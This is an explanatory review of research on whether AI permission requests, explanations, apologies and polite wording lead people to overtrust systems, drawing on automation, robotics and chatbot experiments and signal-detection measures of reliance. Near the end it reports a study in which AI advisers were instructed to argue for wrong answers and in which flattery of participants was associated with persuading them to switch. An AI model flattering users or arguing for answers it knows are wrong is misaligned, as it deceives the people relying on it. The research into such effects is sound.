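# Do permission requests, explanations and apologies make people overtrust AI systems?

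## What overtrust is and how it is measured

Overtrust is trust in a machine that exceeds what the machine can do. The term comes from research on automation, where psychologists and engineers wanted to know why trained operators sometimes kept relying on a failing system. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gives the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators can also trust automation too little, as in some paper mills where they rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

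AI assistants, chatbots and robots raise the same problem, but their designers can also have them ask before acting, explain their answers and apologise for mistakes. Researchers disagree about how this affects users. Some think these behaviours raise trust regardless of the system's competence, because people respond to machines socially. Others think the system's track record and the user's prior expectations matter far more. Another view is that asking permission protects people by giving them a chance to refuse. Deciding between these views requires a definition of overtrust that an experiment can measure, and everyday talk of "trusting AI" conflates several different things.

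### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on, accepting an answer, following a robot or clicking "approve". Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do.

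Calibration is the fit between trust and capability. Lee and See draw it as a graph with the system's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Someone who feels equally confident in a system that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. A claim of overtrust always has to specify the task, because a user with one overall opinion of an assistant that summarises documents well but does arithmetic badly could distrust its summaries and overtrust its arithmetic.

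Warranted trust matches the system's competence at the task in hand. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter condition from the automation literature, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. If a charming apology raises a wary user's trust to the right level, the match is luck, because the apology would presumably have raised it just as much for a worse system.

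Robotics researchers often include risk in the definition. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, cite a definition in which a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the chance of a mistake, the loss it would cause, or both. Unlike the graph, this definition covers someone who knows a system's exact error rate but misjudges the loss an error would cause.

### Competence and intentions

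*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Competence trust is the belief that an assistant has the skills to do what it should. Alignment trust is the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. Too much competence trust is most dangerous when users lack the expertise to challenge the assistant's advice, for example when they hand over their finances to it. A sense of friendliness or familiarity can produce alignment trust even in people who know they are talking to a machine.

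Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguish performance trust from moral trust, in which they include perceived sincerity. An AI system doesn't need morals for people to place moral trust in it; they only have to treat it as if it had them. Courtesies seem more likely to affect moral trust than performance trust. An apology may make a system seem sincere, but on its own it doesn't indicate whether the next answer will be right. A questionnaire that mixes the two kinds of trust could therefore make a rise in perceived goodwill look like a rise in perceived competence.

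Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that justified trust requires evidence of competence and alignment from both the assistant and its developer. Competence is much easier to test, because researchers can use tasks with known answers as a benchmark and have no equivalent for motives. Overtrust here refers to trust in competence.

### Courtesies, and the two parts of a permission request

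A courtesy is considerate conduct that does not itself change how competent the system is. The main ones are asking permission, explaining, apologising, polite wording and not interrupting. Interest in them is old for the field. Lee and See already mention "computer etiquette", the idea that software works better with people when it behaves acceptably for its role and setting, and they accept that trust can form through analogy and feeling as well as analysis. The category is slightly blurred, because an explanation can also contain the detail that lets a user spot an error. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, is a related problem, but it differs from politeness because it changes what the system gets right.

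Permission requests need the most care because they combine a social signal with a possible transfer of control. A system that asks "May I send this email?" may seem cautious or respectful, and the user can stop the email by saying no.

The transfer is possible but not guaranteed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as two processes, monitoring and intervention, and monitoring depends on whether the person can detect the relevant cues. A permission request lets the user intervene, but if it shows a command the user cannot read, it does not help them monitor, and they have no basis for deciding whether to refuse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports evidence that people who rely too heavily on a system can miss its errors, but also cases in which human operators caught them.

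Comparing a system that asks permission with one that just acts changes both the signal and the user's control, so any difference in trust could come from either. To isolate the signal, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same power to stop the action and vary only whether, or how politely, the system asks. Giving one group a working cancel button but no permission request would isolate the effect of control.

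### Why a higher trust rating does not show overtrust

If an apology raises average trust from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, we can't tell whether users now overtrust the system, because no rule converts points on the scale into percentages of correct answers. The apology may have improved their calibration if they began below the diagonal on Lee and See's graph, where trust is lower than capability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much existing work for collecting a single overall rating, even though calibration is a relation between trust and capability. Some studies can't compare the two because they have no measure of system performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, one such study, instead asked users whether their own trust was well matched to the system, which an overtrusting user is badly placed to judge.

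Ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Everett and colleagues describe people who report trusting an AI system but do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their judgements about as much in response to either. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) cited hallucinations and weak mathematics as reasons for distrusting AI, but relied on it heavily, largely because it was easy to access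 and they could ask it questions anonymously.

Counting how often people use a system does not show whether they overtrust it. Ullrich and colleagues treat the decision to use a robot as a proxy for overtrust, but acknowledge that habit or inattention could produce the same behaviour. It is also sensible to use a very good system often.

### Two acceptance rates

An experiment needs to record separately how often people accept the system's output when it is right and when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Either rate alone is misleading. For example, a courtesy such as an apology that cuts the share of wrong outputs accepted from 40% to 20% is not a success if it makes users equally reluctant to accept right ones.

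Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of this kind and found three ways of scoring them. The traditional method compares the final decision with the advice, so a person who would have made the same mistake unaided still counts as overreliant. In a newer method, people give their own answer first, and researchers count only the cases where they then switched to correct advice or resisted incorrect advice. The least common method, used in two studies, measures whether the system's influence made the final decision better or worse. Twenty of the 22 studies collected an initial answer, which makes the second and third methods possible.

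Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, turns the two acceptance rates into two more useful numbers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice by treating accepted correct advice as a hit and accepted incorrect advice as a false alarm. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also sets out, are:

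d′ = z(right accepted) − z(wrong accepted)

c = −[z(right accepted) + z(wrong accepted)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones; it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The acceptance threshold, c, is how much convincing the person needs. It is negative for someone who leans towards accepting and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting. (The formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong outputs varies by the same amount.)

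Permission requests, explanations and apologies could change either sensitivity or the threshold. An explanation that exposes a bad inference should raise sensitivity. Polite wording is the same on good and bad answers, so it doesn't help users tell them apart, and any effect it has would probably be mostly on the threshold.

People do not necessarily start out too accepting of AI answers. Across the 10 datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, in fields from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a sensitivity of roughly 0.4 and a threshold of roughly +0.6, which means that people were poor at telling right AI answers from wrong ones and reluctant to change their own. The figures exclude cases where the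 person and the AI agreed from the start.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up to show how the measures work. A system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. One group of users sees its answers in blunt wording, and another sees the same answers in polite wording. Users who reject an answer supply their own, which is equally likely to be right whichever answer they rejected.

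| | Blunt wording | Polite wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.29 | −0.77 |
| Questions users answer themselves | 32 | 19 |
| Total correct if users are right half the time | 72 | 72.5 |
| Total correct if users are right 80% of the time | 81.6 | 78.2 |

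Politeness barely changes how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, but it makes them accept more of both. Overreliance rises from 12 wrong answers accepted to 18. This does not lower the total score of users who would be right half the time on their own. But users who would be right 80% of the time get 3.4 fewer answers right, which leaves them below the 80 they would have scored without the system.

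The reason is that polite wording brings 13 extra acceptances, of which 7 are right. Those acceptances improve results only for users whose own accuracy is below 7 in 13, or about 54%. Real tasks fall on both sides of that threshold. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so taking more advice would have helped. In another, on judging whether book reviews were positive, people were slightly better than the AI (88% against 84%). People do not reliably notice which situation they are in. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes users who defer to automation on difficult tasks even when they would tell the cases apart better on their own.

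Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think this kind of problem shows that the usual definition of overreliance is faulty. A team that does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone would seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet most of its mistakes may come from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition calls relying too much. They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree. Someone overrelies if they side with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. They then divide the lost payoff into a part due to relying too much or too little and a part due to failing to tell good advice from bad, which roughly correspond to threshold and sensitivity. The proposal is reasonable, but it requires knowing how people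 would have answered unaided. Counting accepted errors is cruder but still worth doing, as long as the count isn't treated as a measure of harm.

Harm also depends on how serious each error is. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a way to test how well people work with AI in which a serious failure caps the score rather than just deducting points. In the invented example, the half-point gain for weaker users is calculated as if accepting a wrong answer did the same harm as making a mistake of their own. If it does even 10% more harm, the polite wording leaves them worse off.

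## The view that courtesy raises trust regardless of competence

In the invented example, polite wording led users to accept more of a system's answers, whether right or wrong. One view of courtesy predicts that real users behave in much the same way. Its premise is that most people can't see much of the systems they depend on. A pilot rarely knows the logic behind an engine alert, and someone asking a chatbot for advice can't trace how it reached its answer. People who can't inspect a system's competence have to judge it by something else, such as its manners, which are easy to observe.

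### Two shortcuts to trust

Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on systems too complex for them to understand fully, and they describe three ways it forms. The analytic way is to weigh evidence, such as how often the system has been right. This takes time and attention, and people seldom do it thoroughly. The analogical way is to put the system in a category and give it the trust that category normally gets. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because they trust the training and regulation behind the job. The affective way is to go by feeling, and people tend to trust what they find pleasant to deal with.

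Courtesy could raise trust through either the analogical or the affective route. A system that waits its turn behaves like a good colleague, and people expect good colleagues to know their job. It is also more pleasant to use. Lee and See warned that, through analogy, good manners could lead people to put a system in the wrong category and form distorted expectations of what it can do. They also thought that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse. If so, users might excuse errors in a pleasant system that they would hold against an unpleasant one.

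Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested a similar shortcut, using a label instead of courtesy. Their 41 students viewed simulated radar images for one second each, then said whether an enemy target was present, with advice from a detection aid. Some students read that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores, and others read that it was obsolete, with inferior scores. The advice was equally good in both groups.

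The description made no significant difference when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the aid gave its confidence as 50%, students with the "expert" aid reported a target on 15.7 of 24 trials, against 12.8 for those with the "novice" aid. Their false alarm rate was also higher, at 68% of the trials without a target against 58%. This looks like a lower acceptance threshold, and it appeared only where students couldn't see well enough to judge for themselves, as the shortcut account predicts. But the students were reasonable to act on a statement about test scores, which is evidence of competence even if it is false, whereas politeness gives a user much less reason to expect accuracy.

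### Computers as social actors

Both shortcuts come from research on how people trust each other, so the argument also depends on people treating machines socially. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that they do in *The Media Equation* (1996). They took established findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiments again. Many of the findings still held. For example, people tend to like others whose personalities resemble their own, and they also tend to prefer software that seems to have a personality like theirs.

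A few cues are enough to trigger these responses. *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021) lists eight from this line of research, including language, a voice, a face, signs of emotion, autonomy and doing a job that a person used to do. Owners grew attached even to Giga Pets, cheap electronic toys of the 1990s that had few of these cues, and a chatbot has several.

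However, people do not transfer every social habit to machines. Lee and See describe an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. Operators who thought others would see them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand over to the supposed colleague, but this concern did not make them more likely to hand over to the machine. Whether the link between manners and trust carries over to machines therefore needs to be tested directly.

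### The flight simulator experiment

The best-known test is in Parasuraman and Miller's *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004). They focused on machinery with no face or voice, in settings where a failure could kill people. They first suggested that breaches of etiquette lay behind well-known failures of trust. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, a frayed antenna cable had cut off satellite positioning, and the system did little to draw attention to the loss. A human navigator who lost the signal would have spoken up, so the crew may have taken silence to mean that all was well. Pilots had the opposite problem with early collision-warning systems, which raised so many apparent false alarms that they seemed like a subordinate who keeps giving needless warnings.

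Parasuraman and Miller acknowledged that these were only interpretations, and ran an experiment to get firmer evidence. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, used a flight simulator in which they steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand. An automated aid monitored the engines, warned of possible faults and told the participants which readings to check. Its advice was correct for either 6 or 8 of every 10 malfunctions.

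The experimenters also varied how the aid delivered its advice. With good etiquette, it gave a five-second warning before advising, stayed silent if the user was already making the check it would have suggested, and waited for the user to finish one query before prompting the next. With poor etiquette, it interrupted without warning, told users to do what they were already doing, and urged them on to the next query too soon. Users noticed the difference, and one said the impatient version "really bugged me".

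Users diagnosed engine faults more accurately when the aid's advice was more reliable (p < 0.01) and when its etiquette was good (p < 0.05), and good etiquette helped at both levels of reliability. Users with the patient aid that was right 60% of the time diagnosed almost as many faults correctly as users with the impatient aid that was right 80% of the time, and the difference was not significant. Trust ratings also rose with both reliability and etiquette. On its face, this strongly supports the view, since better manners had roughly the same effect as a 20-point gain in accuracy.

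Parasuraman and Miller ran a control group of four people to check whether any interruption, rude or not, would hurt someone busy flying a plane. The group received general reminders not to neglect the engines. Some reminders came politely, after a warning or only when the user was free, and others came at any moment. Reliability still affected both diagnosis and trust, but the timing of the reminders had no significant effect on either. Parasuraman and Miller concluded that the harm in the main experiment came from the rudeness of nagging people with instructions they were already following, and that users could more easily ignore a general reminder.

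### Better manners or a better aid

Sixteen participants are very few for an experiment with four conditions. The finding that good etiquette offset low reliability rests partly on the absence of a significant difference, and a sample this small could easily miss a real one. The control group provides even weaker evidence, because four people are too few to reveal anything but a large effect of timing, and the reminders differed from the original advice in content as well as in rudeness. Parasuraman and Miller called the results preliminary.

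In this experiment, "etiquette" meant when the aid spoke and whether it repeated what the user already knew. The experiment did not compare polite words with blunt ones, and the aid never apologised or asked permission. The five-second warning was the closest thing to a permission request, but it only announced that advice was coming.

The main difficulty with this view is that diagnosis improved along with trust. Interrupting a check halfway through makes it harder, so an aid that waits is more useful even if its advice is no more accurate. Users therefore had good reason to place more trust in the aid that waited. Their trust was excessive only if it made them believe the advice was more accurate than it was.

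The published results include only correct diagnoses and trust ratings, not how often users followed the aid when it was wrong, so they cannot show whether users overtrusted it. The improvement in diagnosis does not show this either. Someone who blindly followed the less reliable aid would have diagnosed 60% of the faults correctly. If users would have done worse than that without the aid, blind deference would have raised their scores, as careful use would. The results are therefore equally compatible with overtrust and with good use of a well-timed aid.

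Parasuraman and Miller anticipated the worry that developers might neglect accuracy if a system could put on "a nice face". They replied that users performed best, and trusted the aid most, when it was both reliable and polite. This is a good answer for a designer who wants the best overall performance, but it is less reassuring for users. If trust followed the same pattern as diagnosis, people trusted a patient aid that was wrong 40% of the time about as much as an impatient one that was wrong 20% of the time, which would make their trust a poor guide to which aid gave better advice.

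### Polite words from robots

Experiments on robots have varied wording more directly. *How a robot should give advice* (Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler, 2013) compared plain instructions with two softer styles, one using hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" and the other using discourse markers such as "well" and "you know". According to *Teaching robots linguistic hedges and discourse markers* (Steele, 2014), actors played helpers giving instructions to novice bakers making cupcakes. The researchers made duplicate videos with a robot superimposed over the human helper and the soundtrack unchanged. Viewers then rated how considerate, controlling and likeable each helper was.

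Either style made the helpers seem more considerate and likeable and less controlling, but using both together brought no further gain. Discourse markers improved impressions of the robot even more than impressions of the human, possibly because viewers were surprised to hear a robot talk that way. If so, the robot's advantage may fade as people get used to it.

These results support the first step of the affective route, from politeness to liking. They don't show whether liking leads to trust, because the viewers did not rate the robot's accuracy or have to follow its advice. "I think" literally means that the speaker is unsure, but as Fussell remarks in Steele's article, people hedge to be polite "even when they know exactly". A robot's hedges would give users useful information if it hedged only when it was likely to be wrong, but if it hedged every instruction to sound pleasant, users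 couldn't tell which instructions to doubt and might learn to ignore hedges even when the robot was unsure.

Strait, Canning and Scheutz (2014), in *Let Me Tell You!*, questioned whether people's reactions to a video of a robot would hold when they dealt with the robot themselves. They split 45 people into three equal groups. One group watched a robot teach someone to draw, one took the lesson over a remote link, and one took it with the robot in the room. Each person received both direct and polite instructions. The polite ones added things like praise, reasons and "let's".

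Polite speech made the robots more likeable and less controlling overall, which matches the earlier result. But only the people watching videos found the polite robot significantly more considerate. Asked which style they would prefer in future, 12 of the 15 viewers chose polite speech, while 9 of 15 chose direct speech in each of the two groups that took the lesson. A split of 9 to 6 is too close to even to show that learners disliked politeness, but they didn't share the viewers' strong preference for it. Someone trying to draw a koala probably cares more about getting the next instruction quickly, and much of the evidence for polite robots comes from people who only watched.

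### From liking to believing

Courtesy causes overtrust only if it changes what people believe about competence, and some experiments suggest that it can. Spain and Madhavan (2009) gave people an aid that was polite, neutral or rude but always equally reliable. People trusted the polite version more than the rude one, and judged it more reliable than either of the others. This result is closer to the view's central claim than anything in the flight simulator experiment, because participants came away with a false belief about how the aids compared. However, a higher rating is not necessarily an overestimate.

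Jucks and colleagues (2018) found a similar but less consistent effect when students listened to a smart speaker that was either polite or rude. The students rated the polite speaker as more accurate but no more expert. If politeness had changed their view of its abilities, both ratings should have risen. One explanation is that a pleasant impression raised their ratings of whatever they had no firm basis for judging. Like the cupcake viewers, the students were only an audience and did not have to decide whether to act on an answer.

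Research on self-driving cars also supports this view. Lee and Lee (2022) reported that the more polite people found a car's speech, the more they trusted both its kindness and its driving performance. But people rated politeness as well as trust, so someone who already liked the car may have rated it highly on everything.

### When rudeness raised reliance

If courtesy makes people less wary, it should make them rely on a system more. Two later studies based on the flight simulator experiment complicate that prediction.

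de Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009), in *Could you be a little nicer?*, asked 14 people to send unmanned vehicles to rescue sites in a firefighting simulation. An assistant recommended which vehicle to send, in a friendly or a rude tone of voice, and was 80% or 60% reliable. People were more accurate with the rude voice. The experimenters also asked questions during the task to check how well people were following events, and scores dropped when the assistant was friendly and only 60% reliable. That combination is the one that should worry anyone who holds this view, because people were paying least attention to a system that needed watching. Still, this was a preliminary result from a very small group, and inattention is not a direct measure of trust.

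The larger study, by Guyton at Clemson University, analysed data from 204 students. One aim was to test whether the effects of etiquette depend on the stakes, so some students played a taxi dispatcher matching cars to customers, and others played a military commander matching friendly units to enemy ones. The tasks were otherwise the same. In each, an aid listed possible pairings, either unsorted or ranked from best to worst, and its calculations were right 80% or 60% of the time.

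Etiquette here meant the wording of the feedback after each answer. The polite version praised correct answers and apologised for incorrect ones ("I'm sorry, that's incorrect, you will get the next one"). The rude version acknowledged correct answers curtly and used red to blame people for mistakes, for instance by telling dispatchers that they had cost the company the fare.

Guyton expected politeness to improve both performance and trust, but it improved neither. In the taxi task, students with rude feedback chose the right pairing 68.9% of the time, against 64.3% for those with polite feedback, and in the military task there was no real difference. Accuracy was also higher with rude feedback when the aid ranked its suggestions (about 74% against 71%), and in that condition students said they relied on the aid more. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance,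 workload, automation reliance*, the published version of the study, reports that rudeness increased automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. This improved performance when the aid was most capable, but rude feedback also increased people's workload and lowered their self-confidence.

That drop in confidence may explain the whole pattern. People weigh an aid's ability against their own, so someone who keeps hearing that they have failed has a reason to rely on the aid, whether or not they find it polite. Praise would have the opposite effect. Guyton counts one result in favour of polite automation: students who received polite feedback scored 66.7 on a question about how confident they were that they could manage without the aid, against 62.8 for the others. But this question measures students' trust in themselves, and a higher score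 is a reason to use the aid less.

Guyton's study is an imperfect test of the flight simulator result because its polite or rude feedback came after the decision and concerned the user's performance, while the earlier experiment varied how the advice was delivered. The two kinds of feedback also differed in colour and length, so students may have done better with the rude version partly because it was brief and hard to miss. Guyton's statistical tests appear to count each student's four blocks of trials as separate observations, which would make differences between the polite and rude groups look more certain than they are. The effects on reliance and self-confidence were small, each accounting for about 1% of the variation, and may not be real.

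The same flaw would have made it easier to find an effect of manners on overall trust, but Guyton found none. On a scale from 40 to 400, trust averaged 222 with either kind of feedback in the military task, and 225 with polite feedback and 224 with rude feedback in the taxi task. Reliability did affect trust, which averaged 232 for the aid that was right 80% of the time and 214 for the one that was right 60% of the time. The design made an effect of reliability easier to detect, since every student used the aid at both levels of reliability but saw only one style of feedback. Still, a gap of at most one point is little evidence that politeness made these students trust the aid more.

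## The view that performance and prior expectations matter more than manners

Guyton's students gave the more reliable aid higher trust ratings and barely reacted to its manners. On a rival account of overtrust, this result is typical because people expect machines to perform well and lower that expectation only when they see one fail. Courtesy can add little to the trust new users already have, and users who have just seen a failure have better evidence than the system's tone. Overtrust can still be common on this account, but it comes from failures that users don't notice.

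Some evidence suggests that expectations matter before a system has done anything. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment with real payoffs in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to overrely on it. They followed the advice even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's existing attitudes to robots were associated with how much they trusted the robot they met.

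### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to an adviser as they gain experience with it. In four preregistered experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then each discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 (since retired by OpenAI) in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

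The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. Over the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation (feedback), and others never did.

| Share who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
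|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: AI, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: AI, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4: AI, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: human, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

The rates are lower in Experiment 3 because the task was harder for the adviser. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants felt unsure about the fifth question. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

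### What feedback changed

When people received feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. Experiment 3 assigned people to feedback at random, so differences between groups of participants are unlikely to explain the result.

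People noticed some errors without help. Across the four experiments, AI advisers persuaded 82% of those who disagreed with them in the first conversation when defending a right answer, and 60% when defending a wrong one. But without feedback, resisting a wrong answer did not make people warier of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who resisted were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

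Even with feedback, participants calibrated their trust only partly. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice in the fifth conversation. The 67% who took the advice in Experiment 3 also overrelied on it, because they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Their trust was reasonable given the adviser's perfect record, but they couldn't tell from that record whether this particular answer was right.

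These results support the view that failures lower trust, but only when someone points them out. Outside a laboratory, often no one does, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the results of bad financial or career advice can take years to appear. The participants also had no financial reason to be accurate and had only five short conversations in one session, so people with more at stake might learn faster.

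### Expectations or arguments

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In Experiment 4, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers in 83% of all conversations and with human advisers in 65%. The gap was already present in the first conversation, when 83% of participants who disagreed with an AI adviser switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser.

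"Lost rather than gained" is a little too strong. In Experiment 1, the always-right adviser's success rate rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. In Experiment 4, the planned comparison showed no significant gain from a good record, but it was skewed because advisers defended right answers more often in the first conversation than in the last. In a fairer comparison that the researchers added afterwards, the AI's success rate rose from 74% to 90%.

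It is also unclear whether prior expectations explain the high start. The instructions in Experiment 4 mentioned only "an advisor", although 94% of people who had talked to the AI later identified it correctly. The AI may simply have argued better, since its messages were about four times as long as the human ones and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people.

Another part of Experiment 3 helps to separate the effect of the AI's reputation from that of its arguments. Some participants had no conversation and saw only an answer, without reasons, labelled as coming from "The LLM Assistant". If the AI's reputation were enough, most people should have followed it. Among those who received feedback, only about 30% of people who disagreed with the first such message followed it, compared with 61% to 74% of those who had a conversation. The instructions called the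 assistant "experimental", which may have put some people off. Still, Berger and colleagues found a similar figure, 34%, for people adopting correct AI answers they had disagreed with. These numbers don't rule out an effect of expectations, but most of the high starting reliance seems to come from the conversation itself, and manners are part of any conversation.

### A polite robot that makes mistakes

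*Understandable Robots* (Kumar, 2021) describes an experiment that varied politeness and mistakes separately. A robot arm fetched coloured cubes, which the participant arranged in an order shown on a screen. The polite version greeted people and let them choose the next cube. The other version skipped the greeting and brought the cubes in its own order. Each version either worked correctly or brought the wrong cubes, and every participant tried all four combinations.

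On a five-point scale, trust averaged 4.70 when the robot worked correctly and 1.92 when it made mistakes. Politeness made no significant difference, with averages of 3.17 for the polite robot and 3.45 for the other (p = 0.17). Enjoyment and satisfaction followed the same pattern.

The sample was very small. Kumar's main text gives 30 participants, but the appendix that reports the experiment gives 19 engineering students, and the percentages only make sense for 19. A sample of that size is enough to detect the huge effect of mistakes but could easily miss a modest effect of politeness. Ratings of the correct robot were also so close to the maximum that politeness could hardly have raised them. But the faulty robot's ratings had room to rise, and if politeness had protected it, its average rating should have been higher when it was polite. In fact, 13 of the 19 students chose the polite robot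 that made mistakes as their least favourite.

One reason may be that the polite robot gave people some real control. A robot that asks which cube you want and then brings a different one has ignored your decision as well as made a mistake. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of politeness from the effect of offering a choice. It also measured only ratings, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have relied on the robot.

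### Competence and delegation

In a larger experiment, reported in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) did ask people how much they would leave to a robot. Through a website, 373 Italian adults told a small humanoid robot which blocks to move to build a tower, and watched videos of it either succeeding or failing. An agreeable version of the robot stood up, gestured and spoke cheerfully about working together, while a disagreeable one stayed seated and said things like "Alright, if I really have to, I'll move it".

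Participants then said how much of the next tower they would let the robot build on its own. On a five-point scale, willingness to delegate averaged 3.91 after a success and 2.64 after a failure. The robot's personality had no significant overall effect on delegation or on trust in its abilities. It did affect how friendly and pleasant people found the robot, but those feelings did not predict delegation, whereas trust in its abilities did. This fits poorly with the idea that people rely on a system because they like it.

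The researchers also varied whether the robot moved extra blocks without being told to, and the effect of agreeableness differed between the two cases. Among robots that failed while doing only as instructed, the agreeable one scored 3.03 for delegation and the disagreeable one 2.25. Among those that failed after taking extra steps, the agreeable one scored 2.16 and the disagreeable one 2.76. Good manners may have made people more lenient towards an obedient robot and harsher towards one that overstepped. The eight groups averaged fewer than 50 people, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but the lack of an overall effect could be due to two opposite effects cancelling out.

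Comparing the size of the effects is also less informative than it seems, because a robot that completes its task differs so much from one that fails that competence was likely to show the larger effect. In the flight simulator experiment, where the aids differed by only 20 percentage points in accuracy, etiquette affected diagnosis roughly as much as reliability did. Even if competence always mattered more, courtesy could still lead people to overtrust a system, whatever its level of competence.

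Failures do not always lower trust, either. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) had people assemble and take apart an object with a real robot. The robot's faults made no significant difference to how trustworthy, or even how competent, people thought it was. People in a staged fire evacuation followed a robot that they had already seen perform badly.

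### Flattery in the transcripts

The evidence that fits this view least well comes from Jones and colleagues' own transcripts. They used a language model to label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as using mathematics, making false statements and flattering the participant. Among participants who began by disagreeing with an AI adviser, flattery was the strategy most associated with switching. The odds of switching were 1.55 times as high when the adviser flattered them, and 1.83 times as high after the researchers allowed for the other features.

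This doesn't show that flattery changed anyone's mind, because the researchers didn't assign it at random. Advisers may praise people who have already begun to change their minds, and they did flatter participants more when the participants already agreed. To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues looked only at the adviser's opening message and controlled for the length of the participant's first message, whether it asked a question, and whether it disagreed or probed. The association remained, with odds 2.49 times as high. But people who are easy to persuade might still write hesitant or friendly first messages that invite praise. The researchers say that establishing a cause would require random assignment.

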